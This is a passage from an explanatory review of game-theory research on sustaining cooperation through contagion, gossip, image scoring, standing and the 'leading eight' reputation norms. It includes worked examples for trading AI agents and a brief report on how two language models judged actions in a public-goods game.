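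The theorem requires the number of committed defectors to be uncertain, but they need not be a large share of the population. Its smoothness assumption is roughly that, as N grows, n and n + 1 committed defectors become about equally likely for every n. This holds if each player is independently a committed defector with a fixed probability. It fails if everyone knows that the number is even, since a single player imitating a committed defector would make it appear odd. Sugaya and Wolitzky call that case artificial. They also expect that patient players could cooperate if they knew the exact number in advance, because they would eventually notice an extra defector.

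### Splitting into smaller groups

A small group may contain no committed defectors. In their draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate the best size for a group of very patient, anonymous players who each trade at a rate proportional to the group's size, N. Each player is a committed defector with probability z. Under plain contagion, a group cooperates forever if it has no committed defectors and collapses otherwise, so a member's expected payoff is proportional to N(1 − z)^N. This is largest when N is about 1/z.

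If z is 1 per cent, the best group size is about 100 agents, and a group that size has a 37 per cent chance of containing no committed defector. A million agents would form 10,000 groups, of which roughly 3,700 would keep cooperating. Strategies that let cooperation decline gradually with each extra defector might allow groups of (1 + g)/(z min(g, l)) agents, or 200 in the dataset trade. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that such strategies exist but have not proved it.

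The players here are already as patient as they can be, and larger groups become worthwhile only if z falls. This differs from the usual explanation for small circles of trust, which is that people meet outsiders too rarely to punish them. That explanation implies that more patient people could form larger circles.

### Recognising partners is not enough

Agents that can recognise each other can punish a defector without punishing everyone. When (1 − δ)N is small, retaliation within each pair still works, and one bad partner does not affect an agent's other relationships. But in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when (1 − δ)N is large and players cannot communicate, average payoffs again approach those of mutual defection.

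Third parties must then punish the cheater, so they have to find out who cheated. If they can't talk to each other, they can learn only from how their partners act. Each match gives an agent one bit of information, since its partner either cooperates or defects.

A single bit carries very little information about a large population. Suppose a yes-or-no signal depends on how many of N players are defectors. Each player has the most influence when the signal switches near the expected number of defectors, and even then changes the signal with a probability of only about 1/√N. With k signals, each covering a separate group of N/k players, this probability rises to about √(k/N). To keep each player's influence from vanishing as N grows, k must grow in proportion to N. Sugaya and Wolitzky use information theory to prove that no other way of encoding the information avoids this requirement.

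Collecting on the order of N bits takes on the order of N periods, and a punishment that late does little to deter an agent that cares mainly about the next 1/(1 − δ) periods. For δ = 0.99, g = l = 1 and 1 per cent committed defectors, their inequalities imply that ordinary agents cooperate at most 28 per cent of the time in a population of a million, and at most 2.8 per cent in a population of 100 million.

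Public announcements face a similar limit. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) studies games in which every player sometimes errs and everyone sees the same signal each period, which carries an amount of information K. Cooperation fails when (1 − δ)N/K is large. The paper finds that random audits, which reveal what a few individuals did, make nearly the best possible use of the signal. Suppose a market audits 1 per cent of its agents each period and permanently excludes any cheat it finds. Ignoring errors, an agent with g = 1 is deterred if 0.01 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.99. That threshold does not depend on N, although the number of audits must grow with N. If the market instead punished everyone whenever total cooperation fell too low, 1/(1 − δ) would have to grow almost exponentially with N.

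What the community can do to the individuals it identifies also matters. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, show that a large population cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some players never contribute, even if it can reward contributors. It can sustain them if it can penalise non-contributors.

### Gossip

In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky remove the one-bit limit by letting partners talk before they act. Each agent keeps a blacklist of those it believes have cheated an ordinary agent. Partners exchange lists and add any new names to their own, and then each cooperates unless the other is on its list.

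Gossip spreads a cheat's name as fast as contagion spreads defection. The same doubling arithmetic suggests that almost everyone in a population of a million knows the name within about 24 periods. The cheat cannot prevent this by keeping quiet, because the victim and everyone the victim tells will pass the name on. Cooperation is therefore possible whenever (1 − δ) log N is small. Contagion needs the same condition when there are no committed defectors, but agents learn from it only that someone has cheated, not who. No system that relies on pairs meeting can spread the news much faster, because at most 2^t agents can have heard of a defection after t periods.

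Sugaya and Wolitzky show that any cooperative equilibrium in this setting needs messages long enough to mark each member of a sizeable fraction of the population as good or bad. One bit for each of a million agents comes to 125 kilobytes per conversation, which is far too much for people but very little for software.

The simple blacklist is only an approximate equilibrium, meaning that an agent could gain slightly by departing from it. An agent that punishes a cheat also defects and might be blacklisted for it, but this is easy to fix by listing only agents that defect while their partner cooperates. A more serious problem arises in the unlikely event that almost everyone is a committed defector. Two ordinary agents who discover this have no reason to cooperate with each other, because they will hardly ever meet again. If agents worry that others might believe this has happened, cooperation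 can break down even when it has not.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, in which agents cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are ordinary. Each report lists everyone who passed it on, and agents judge a player only by reports whose chain of senders excludes that player. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe these strategies as too complicated to be a literal account of real behaviour. They also assume that committed defectors use conversation to win cooperation for themselves rather than to do as much damage as possible.

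### What the theorems leave open

Both impossibility results are weaker when agents' types (committed defector or ordinary) are correlated. The theorem for anonymous agents allows correlation only if the number of committed defectors remains smoothly distributed. It no longer applies if either all agents are committed defectors or none are, as might happen if they were copies of one program with a shared fault. An ordinary agent would then know that every other agent is ordinary too. When partners recognise each other, the proof assumes that types are independent to count the bits needed. It rules out cooperation in fewer cases as correlation rises, and in none when correlation is perfect. The positive results about gossip still hold when types are correlated.

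The anonymous theorem also assumes that everyone is about equally likely to meet everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend it to uneven matching if the square of the ratio of the highest to the lowest meeting probability is below 1 + g. In the dataset trade, this means no pair can be more than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as any other, and most real markets are more clustered than that. They also leave open how patient agents must be when partners recognise each other and there are no committed defectors, but every agent makes occasional errors at a constant rate.

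Wolitzky notes that with recognisable partners, cooperation still fails if each player also sees a fixed number of extra signals every period, such as the latest actions of ten randomly chosen players. Another gap is that this assumes the signals are unrelated to whom the player will meet next. A buyer that can see what its next seller did last time does not need records on a million sellers, and Wolitzky points out that such information can sometimes sustain cooperation even in an infinite population.

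## Does it work to help only those who have helped others?

The simplest rule based on a stranger's last action is to help if they helped and refuse if they refused. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) combines two papers on this rule, the first based mainly on simulations and the second on algebra. Both use the donation game, with cost c and benefit b.

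Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses, whoever the recipient is. A player's strategy is a whole number k, and the player helps if the recipient's score is at least k. With k = 0, a player helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Players with a very low k help everyone, and those with a very high k help no one.

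### What evolved in the simulations

Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Scores ran from −5 to +5 and k from −5 to +6. Each generation had 125 meetings between a random donor and a random recipient, so each player took part in 2.5 on average, too few for direct reciprocity to matter. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited their parent's strategy but not its score. From a random mixture of strategies, the population moved almost entirely to k = 0, the strictest rule that still helps newcomers, within 150 generations. By generation 166, every other strategy had died out.

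Cooperation prevailed even with two meetings per lifetime. With so few meetings, a defector has only a one-in-four chance of being the donor first and the recipient second, which is the only order in which others can punish it.

Once offspring had a 0.001 chance of adopting a random strategy, the population went through endless cycles in simulations with 300 meetings per generation. Players who discriminated by score drove out defectors. With few defectors left, unconditional helpers did as well as discriminators and spread by chance. Defectors then exploited the unconditional helpers and spread again, until discriminators drove them out. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional helpers from the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer.

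Their second paper calculates thresholds for this cycle. Suppose that b is ten times c, that everyone gives and receives once in each of two rounds, and that the population contains only discriminators and unconditional helpers. If discriminators make up more than 20 per cent, any defectors who appear die out at once. If discriminators make up less than about 11 per cent, defectors take over. Between these thresholds, defectors spread for a while at the expense of the unconditional helpers, but this raises the share of discriminators, who then eliminate the defectors. Frequent invasions therefore protect cooperation by keeping the share of discriminators up. Defectors have a better chance if they appear rarely, because random drift then has time to bring the share of discriminators below 11 per cent.

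### How often players must know the score

So far everyone has known every score. To study partial knowledge, Nowak and Sigmund used a simpler score, which is good if the player helped the last time it was a donor and bad if it refused. An image scorer helps partners with a good score and refuses those with a bad one. It knows a partner's score with probability q and otherwise assumes the score is good.

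Suppose nearly everyone is an image scorer and nobody makes mistakes. All of them have good scores, so a scorer earns b − c from one turn as donor and one as recipient. A defector with a bad score receives help only from donors who do not know about it, and earns (1 − q)b. Image scorers do better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c/b.

Direct reciprocity works only if the probability of meeting again exceeds the same ratio, c/b. Nowak and Sigmund also note the similarity to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favours helping relatives if relatedness exceeds c/b. In the dataset trade, c/b is one half, so an agent would have to know its partner's score more than half the time.

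Players must also live long enough for a bad score to hurt them. A defector keeps its good score until its first turn as donor. If each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, and another round follows with probability w, this initial good score is worth bq/(2 − w) over the defector's lifetime. The image scorer's steady advantage is worth (bq − c)/(2(1 − w)), which is larger if the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c).

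| Chance of knowing the score, q | Rounds needed if c/b = 0.1 | Rounds needed if c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | impossible |
| 0.20 | 3 | impossible |
| 0.10 | impossible | impossible |

It is harder to keep q high in large groups. In another simulation, about ten randomly chosen players observed each meeting, and the number of meetings per generation grew in proportion to group size. Cooperative strategies (k of 0 or less) made up 90 per cent of the population on average in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. If only ten agents in a market of a million saw each trade, the chance that a seller's next partner was among them would be about one in 100,000. Image scoring on that scale needs a published record or very effective gossip.

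### Refusing a cheat costs the refuser

Even with a perfect public record, an image scorer can do worse by refusing to help someone who never helps. Suppose a helper loses c = 1 and the recipient gains b = 2. Ben has a bad score because he never helps. Ann, an image scorer, refuses to help him and gets a bad score herself. Carla, another image scorer, then refuses to help Ann because of that score, so Ann ends up with 0. If Ann had helped Ben, she would have lost 1, kept her good score and received 2 from Carla, for a total of 1. Carla also gets a bad score for refusing Ann, even though Ann had only refused someone who never helps.

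An unconditional helper in Ann's place never runs this risk. So once some players have bad scores, unconditional helpers earn more than image scorers, provided image scorers are common enough that players gain more from a good score than they lose by helping to earn it. Honest mistakes are enough to create bad scores.

Leimar and Hammerstein raised this objection in 2001. They studied a population with a different structure from Nowak and Sigmund's and considered players who misread one another's actions. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, proved that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity when players make errors. In the set-up that Takahashi and Mashima (2006) describe in *The importance of subjectivity in perceptual errors*, members of an infinite population meet in random pairs, everyone starts with a good score, and another round follows with a fixed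 probability. A donor who means to help sometimes fails, but nobody helps by mistake. Unconditional helpers gradually replace image scorers, and defectors then take over.

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, give a short proof. Let ε be the chance that intended help fails, and x the share of image scorers in the population. In each round, everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient. Compared with a defector, an unconditional helper pays c whenever its help succeeds. In return, it gains b in the next round if it meets an image scorer who knows its score and whose help succeeds. Its advantage over a defector is therefore

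(1 − ε)(bqx(1 − ε) − c)

per round. An image scorer tries to help on only some fraction h of its turns as donor. It pays the cost and earns the reward h times as often, so its advantage over a defector is h times as large. Because errors keep producing bad scores, h is below 1. Whenever unconditional helpers do better than defectors, they also do better than image scorers.

The share of image scorers therefore falls until bqx(1 − ε) = c, where all three types earn the same. Nothing keeps the population there, and once chance lowers x slightly, defectors earn the most and take over.

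Suppose 5 per cent of intended help fails (ε = 0.05), players know 90 per cent of scores (q = 0.9), and help gives the recipient b = 2 and takes c = 1 from the helper. A player has a good score if it successfully helped at its last opportunity. In a population almost entirely of image scorers, the share with good scores is therefore G = (1 − ε)(1 − q + qG), which gives G = 0.66. About a third of players have a bad score, though hardly any are defectors. An image scorer earns 0.66 per round, an unconditional helper 0.86 and a defector 0.19, so unconditional helpers can invade but defectors cannot yet. Once image scorers have fallen to about 58 per cent of the population, defectors do as well as everyone else.

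Errors do more harm when donors know more about other players' scores. If q is 1, the only solution for G is zero, because every mistake starts a chain of refusals that nobody interrupts. At lower values of q, some donors interrupt the chain by helping a player whose bad score they have not heard about.

Brandt and Sigmund found that defectors still win no matter how the number of rounds varies. Defectors also win when image scorers distrust strangers instead of trusting them, and when players with a bad score help everyone to regain a good one. Takahashi and Mashima also found that image scoring does not reliably sustain cooperation. They simulated 14 rules for judging a donor from its action and its recipient's reputation, in groups of 300 over 10,000 generations, and only two of the rules reliably sustained cooperation. Donors failed to follow their strategy 2.5 per cent of the time, and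 observers misread actions equally often.

### Why the rule gives no reason to follow it

Clark and colleagues object that players have no incentive to treat good and bad partners differently, because a partner's score doesn't affect a player's own future payoff. Suppose having a good score rather than a bad one raises a player's future payoff by V. Helping costs c and earns V whoever the recipient is. If V is greater than c, the player should help everyone, and if V is smaller, it should help no one. Helping only good partners is optimal only if V equals c, in which case any other choice is just as good.

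Brandt and Sigmund found the same tipping point. In their model a good score is worth bqx(1 − ε), which equals c exactly where all three types earn the same. An image-scoring equilibrium can exist, but it cannot be strict.

Cooperation depends on some players helping only those with good scores, but each player would rather leave this to others. A player who reasoned this way would look only at its own score when deciding whether to help. Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of such players, who cooperated less than 0.1 per cent of the time because no one rewarded a good score. When players considered both their own score and the recipient's, cooperation ranged from 55 to 80 per cent, depending on the rule and on how much they knew.

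Under a standing rule, players who refuse to help a bad partner keep their good standing, so punishing defectors doesn't conflict with keeping a good reputation. Clark and colleagues' tolerant trigger strategies instead use first-order records, which list only a player's own past actions, and players forgive a set number of defections. These strategies work only in games where l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is well above g, the gain from defecting against a cooperator.

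### How image scoring might survive

Nowak and Sigmund already knew of standing, which the economist Robert Sugden had described in 1986, and thought it a good approximation to how human communities work. They defended image scoring because players need to know less to use it. Under standing, an observer can't decide whether a refusal was justified without knowing the recipient's reputation, which may depend in turn on how that recipient treated others. Observers who misjudge a refusal can pass the error on. Brandt and Sigmund add that people in experiments are willing to punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off, as some of Camera and Casari's students did, so a rule that leaves punishers worse off isn't necessarily unrealistic.

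Image scoring could also survive in a stable mixture with unconditional helpers, even if a population of image scorers alone is unstable. Michael Fishman found such a mixture in a model where everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund doubt that this happens outside a laboratory, because people join a population at different times and interact at different moments. They found that defectors win again under those conditions.

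They offer another solution, in which players get to know more of the others as they grow older. An image scorer then refuses more partners later in life. In any round, it keeps the payoff it would have given up to help the bad partners it recognises now, but is penalised only for refusals it made in the previous round, when it recognised fewer. This gives image scorers an advantage over unconditional helpers that they otherwise lack.

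In the example with 5 per cent errors, suppose players know 90 per cent of scores on average over their lives, and knew 80 per cent one round earlier. Image scorers and unconditional helpers then earn the same when about 66 per cent of the population are image scorers. Defectors could invade only if that share fell below about 58 per cent. If players live long enough, the mixture is stable and defectors cannot invade. AI agents' knowledge of scores would also grow over time if each agent kept adding to a file on the others, but a central register open to all from the start would remove the stabilising effect.

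Finer scores might also help. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a wider range of scores let a norm tolerate a few bad actions. Nowak and Sigmund's original whole-number scores have some of this tolerance. They calculated that if everyone uses k = 0 and nobody errs, a population returns to full cooperation even when up to about 74 per cent of players start with a negative score. But high scores do not solve the incentive problem, because a player well above the threshold can refuse an honest partner as safely as a cheat.

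### How people use reputations

Experiments, including Wedekind and Milinski's in 2000, leave little doubt that people reward those who have helped others. Brandt and Sigmund count such experiments as strong support for indirect reciprocity. The experiments do not show that people follow image scoring, because a player who uses standing would also favour helpers. The rules differ in that only image scoring penalises a player for refusing to help a cheat.

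Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether donors treat justified refusals to help differently from unjustified ones. People took turns as donor and recipient, according to the summary of the design in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026). In one condition, donors saw only what their partner had done before. In the other, they also saw how the partner's own recipients had behaved, so they could tell whether a refusal had been justified. The extra information made no difference to how donors treated people who had refused to help a defector. Milinski and colleagues suggested that keeping track of it might demand too much memory.

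Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether information about a partner's past recipients matters. Tateishi and Imada review an experiment by Ule and colleagues in which donors could pay a small fee for this information. Among people who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied only on the partner's own actions as also used information about the recipients. Swakman and colleagues also charged for the information, but found that people used it when the partner had refused someone. They were more likely to help a partner who had refused a bad recipient than one who had refused a good recipient. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels found more cooperation in groups that had information about both the partner's last action and the partner's last recipient than in groups that had information about only the action or no information.

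Tateishi and Imada asked whether people pay more attention to this context within their own group. They divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 imaginary donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The donor had either given or refused, and the recipient had given in either all or none of the previous five rounds. The donor and recipient could each belong to either group.

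Participants rated donors who had refused to help a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who had refused a bad one. Under pure image scoring, the two ratings would be the same. The recipient's reputation mattered much less when donors had helped, and participants rated helping a good recipient about 4 points higher than helping a bad one. This gap was about 6 points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group. Group membership made no clear difference to how participants judged refusals.

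People can therefore tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, at least when they are judging a short description and have nothing else to remember. It is less certain that they act on the difference. When Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would give to each donor themselves, the pattern for refusals reversed. The odds of giving were about three times as high for a donor who had refused a good recipient as for one who had refused a bad recipient. No theory of indirect reciprocity predicts this. Tateishi and Imada suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who gave every time, but say they have no clear explanation. No money depended on the answers, and they call for a repeat with real payments.

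## How do standing norms separate justified refusal from defection?

Under image scoring, Ann lost her good score by refusing to help Ben, who never helps anyone. Sugden's standing rule avoids this flaw because everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Ann therefore keeps her standing when she refuses Ben, and Carla goes on helping her.

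The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Co-operation and limited rationality* explains how Sugden first applied the idea of standing to two players who meet repeatedly. If each copies the other's last move, one accidental defection sets off an endless chain of retaliation. Under Sugden's strategy, a player who defects by mistake makes reparation by cooperating in the next round, when the other player may defect without losing standing. Both then cooperate again. With b = 2 and c = 1, the injured player lost a benefit of 2 and saves a cost of only 1, so the compensation is partial. Sugden regarded the number of rounds of reparation as a convention. If it is too small, players gain by defecting deliberately, and if it is too large, an offender may prefer to give up his standing and keep defecting.

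Sugden also applied standing to a large group, in what he called the mutual aid game, where third parties do most of the refusing.

### Assessment rules and action rules

A social norm in this literature has two parts. The *assessment rule* determines how a donor's reputation changes after it helps or refuses. The *action rule* determines whom a donor should help. Two-valued image scoring and its two best-known alternatives share the same action rule, which is to help good players and refuse bad ones, but they have different assessment rules. The table shows the donor's new reputation after each of the four possible events.

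| Event | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good player | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good player | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad player | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad player | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing excuses a refusal if the recipient is bad. Stern judging also penalises donors who help a bad player. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) named the second norm and noted that it resembles the one in Kandori's work on labels.

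### One accidental refusal

Suppose each player acts once as donor and once as recipient in each round, and everyone knows every reputation. All players are good until Dan tries to help a good player in round 1 and fails.

| Round | Image scoring | Simple standing or stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dan becomes bad | Dan becomes bad |
| 2 | Dan helps someone and recovers; Eve refuses Dan and becomes bad | Dan helps someone and recovers; Eve refuses Dan and stays good |
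| 3 | Eve helps someone and recovers; Finn refuses Eve and becomes bad | Everyone helps |
| 4 | Finn helps someone and recovers; Gail refuses Finn and becomes bad | Everyone helps |

Under image scoring, a donor who follows the action rule always takes on its recipient's reputation, so a bad reputation never disappears. Under the other two norms, it lasts one round. If 5 per cent of intended help fails, the share of good players under those norms, h, satisfies h = 1 − 0.05h, so about 95 per cent of players are good at any time. Under image scoring, no players are good in the long run.

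Simple standing and stern judging lead to different results only if someone departs from the action rule. If Eve helps Dan in round 2 despite his bad reputation, she loses 1 and gains nothing under simple standing. Under stern judging, she also gets a bad reputation, so Finn refuses to give her help worth 2.

Either way, Eve has a reason to treat good and bad players differently, which she lacked under image scoring. Helping costs c in both cases, but she only needs to help good players to keep her good name. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd showed that a standing strategy is evolutionarily stable even with the errors that ruin image scoring.

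### Eight norms out of 4,096

An assessment rule can also take the donor's own previous reputation into account. It then has to cover eight cases, because the donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. The rule can assign a good or bad reputation in each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An action rule specifies whether the donor helps for each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules. Pairing each assessment rule with each action rule gives 4,096 norms.

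Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) searched all of these norms for ones that keep cooperation high and resist invasion even when players sometimes fail to help as intended and observers sometimes report wrongly. Only eight assessment rules passed, each with one matching action rule (Ohtsuki and Iwasa 2006, *The leading eight*). This count treats two norms as the same if they differ only in which label means "good".

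The eight agree on the following points:

- A donor who helps a good player gets or keeps a good name. This lets good players go on cooperating and lets a bad player recover.
- A donor who refuses a good player gets a bad name, whatever its name was before.
- A good donor refuses a bad player and keeps its good name.

These points fix five of the eight cases in the assessment rule. The remaining three can each take either value, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. The table shows how the norms differ, using the names listed in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025).

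| Norm | Good donor helps bad player | Bad donor helps bad player | Bad donor refuses bad player | What a bad donor should do for a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
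| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor should help another bad player only if helping restores the donor's good standing and refusing does not. This holds only under L1 and L2.

Sixteen more norms are cooperative and stable if b is greater than 2c. Under these norms, a bad player regains a good name by refusing to help a good player. This weakens the punishment of a bad name, because its holder saves c by refusing once, so a good name is worth b − c instead of b. The dataset trade narrowly fails this condition because b is exactly 2c.

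### What stability means

A norm is evolutionarily stable here if a tiny minority using any one of the other 15 action rules earns strictly less than the players who follow the norm. The minority can't use its own assessment rule, because the population shares a single public reputation for each player. The test covers only one kind of deviant at a time, so it does not show what happens when several kinds invade together.

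Refusing everyone is also stable, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody rewards it. A population of defectors therefore won't necessarily adopt one of the leading eight. The result shows only that a population already following one of them will keep following it.

The test includes errors because without them everyone would be in good standing, and unconditional helpers could spread by chance, as they did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. With occasional errors, some players are always in bad standing, and a donor who helps them is worse off for it.

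### How much error a norm can survive

Most earlier results on the leading eight norms applied only when errors were very rare. Glynatsi and her co-authors found exact conditions for any error rate by calculating the long-run value of a good reputation. Under simple standing and stern judging, that value is b, the benefit of being helped once. A player keeps its reputation until it next acts as a donor, and since it is equally likely to be donor or recipient each time, it expects to be a recipient once before then.

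Let ε again be the chance that intended help fails. Let η be the chance that a refusal passes for help, perhaps because the cheat hides it, and let ν be the chance that a player receives the opposite of the reputation it should have. A donor who tries to help a good player is more likely to end up with a good name than one who refuses, by (1 − ε)(1 − η)(1 − 2ν). The factor of 2 appears because wrong assignments take good names from helpers and also give them to refusers. Trying to help is worthwhile if this difference multiplied by b exceeds c, or

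b/c > 1/((1 − ε)(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)).

If all three error rates are 5 per cent, the right side is 1/(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90), or about 1.23. The dataset trade has b/c = 2, well above this threshold. The next table gives the threshold at other error rates and compares it with the threshold for staying (L7), which has a longer formula.

| Rate of each kind of error | b/c needed under simple standing or stern judging | b/c needed under staying |
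|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 15% | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 2.09 |

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed the staying norm in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under this norm, a donor who meets a bad player keeps its existing reputation, whether it helps or not. Bad players can therefore recover only by helping a good player, so bad reputations last longer. This makes a good reputation worth more than b. When Glynatsi and colleagues compared all eight norms numerically, staying was stable over the widest range of error rates.

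Other norms are on the edge of stability. One resembles image scoring but forgives some refusals at random. In the dataset trade without errors, it would forgive half of them. Helping and refusing then give exactly the same payoff in every situation, so agents that deviate do no worse than the others, and nothing stops the population from drifting away from cooperation.

### Paying to punish

In the models so far, a donor can only help or refuse. Glynatsi and colleagues add a third action, in which the donor gives up α to take β away from the recipient. If good donors punish bad players instead of refusing them, a good reputation is worth b + β, because it brings help worth b and avoids the loss of β. Players will punish only if they would otherwise lose their own good reputations, and only if α is less than what a good reputation is worth.

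Punishment is most useful when refusals are hard to detect. In the dataset trade, suppose that half of all refusals are mistaken for help and there are no other errors. An agent that refuses then risks a good reputation worth 2, for an expected loss of 1. This only equals the cost of helping, so the norm fails. Adding a fine of 1 for detected refusals raises the expected loss to 1.5, which makes helping the better choice. But every fine leaves both sides worse off. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak concluded in 2009 that indirect reciprocity leaves only a narrow margin in which costly punishment is efficient.

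### Which of the eight does best?

Pacheco and colleagues simulated competition between norms in 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own assessment rule. Within a tribe, members who earned more had more influence on which action rules spread. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's assessment rule shifted towards the winner's. The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b, recording which rules had survived after 9,000 generations. Stern judging became the dominant norm under every form of conflict they tried. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since every meeting offers one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a lost reputation.

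The exact conditions make this result harder to explain, because stern judging and simple standing survive the same error rates. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much deviants lose. They calculated the payoffs of all 15 deviant action rules and found that deviants fall further behind, on average, under stern judging. This fits the earlier example, where Eve lost 1 by helping Dan under simple standing and 3 under stern judging.

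Stern judging performed worse when players had poor information. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021) simulated players on networks, with b = 2 and c = 1, and introduced an unconditional defector about once every ten steps. In some simulations, players could learn a partner's reputation only from that partner's neighbours. When players copied the most successful strategy in the whole population, L3 to L6 failed if each neighbour had less than a 25 per cent chance of seeing the partner's actions. Above 40 per cent, cooperation was almost complete. The other four norms worked with less information, and L7 and L8 were the most robust when players copied only their neighbours.

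L3 to L6 share a weakness that probably contributes to this. Under these norms, a bad player who refuses to help another bad player gets a good name. An unconditional defector refuses everyone, so it can gain a good name this way and then receive help from the next donor. The weakness hardly matters while bad players are rare, but it grows as they become common. A market with an unreliable register might therefore do better with staying than with stern judging, even though stern judging won the contest between tribes, where the error rates were only 0.1 per cent.

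*Three essays on indirect reciprocity* (Marietta Leina, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments comparing standing with image scoring in people. The first used Leimar and Hammerstein's modified version of standing. Image scoring produced more help overall, especially when helping cost everyone the same, but the help did not necessarily go to those who had helped others. Standing was better at directing help to them. When costs differed, people with low costs formed a group whose members helped one another. The second experiment used Sugden's stricter version of standing and reduced image scores to two values, so that both systems had the same structure. This time standing produced more help and more reciprocity than image scoring.

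### Groups of three or more

In many joint projects, a donor can't help one partner without helping the others. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a public goods game in which each member of a group can contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally, including with those who gave nothing. In a group of three, a contributor gets back R/3 from its own contribution, so contributing leaves it worse off whenever R is below 3. Yet if all three contribute, everyone gains as long as R is above 1.

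The main new question is how to treat a group that contains both good and bad players. Wei and colleagues tested all 262,144 combinations of assessment and action rules for three players, with each error rate at 2 per cent. At R = 2, they found 656 stable combinations that support some cooperation. At R = 1.1, only 128 remained, and these also had the highest levels of cooperation. They share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both partners are good. If exactly one partner is bad, a good player withholds its contribution and keeps its good reputation.

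For cooperation to be stable, good players must stop contributing when even one partner is bad. A rare defector in a cooperative population is nearly always grouped with good players, so if they tolerate one bad partner, it can exploit them indefinitely. Groups with two bad partners are so uncommon that the rules for them have little effect on stability, which is why the assigned standing in seven of the assessment rule's twelve cases can be either good or bad. Applying the same principle to groups of four identified 2,048 highly cooperative combinations.

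Halting also hurts the good partner in the group, much as contagion hurts bystanders, and this happens more often in larger groups. If 5 per cent of players have bad reputations, a member of a group of three has only good partners about 90 per cent of the time. In a group of ten, that falls to 63 per cent. Wei and colleagues searched only groups of three and four, so it is unclear how well such a strict rule would work in large groups.

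A population can also get stuck with few good names. In the two-player game, the share of good names under a given norm always settles at the same level, wherever it starts. But 12 of the 128 successful combinations for three players have a second resting point, at which almost everyone is bad. Their norms make it hard for a bad player to recover unless it meets two good partners at once, which hardly ever happens once good players are scarce. If the share of good names falls below a tipping point, it keeps falling. This trap appeared when observers wrongly gave out bad names far more often than good ones. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, it was absent as long as wrongly giving a bad name was no more than about 20 times as common as wrongly giving a good one. Some undeserved good names help a population escape the trap, but they also make defectors harder to identify.

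Wei and colleagues then asked two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge actions in the three-player game. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, as image scoring does. They accepted more refusals after the researchers described the leading eight or explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Even then, they approved less than half the time when a good player withheld its contribution from a group with exactly one bad partner. Free riders could exploit a population that relied on such judgements.

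### One opinion for everyone

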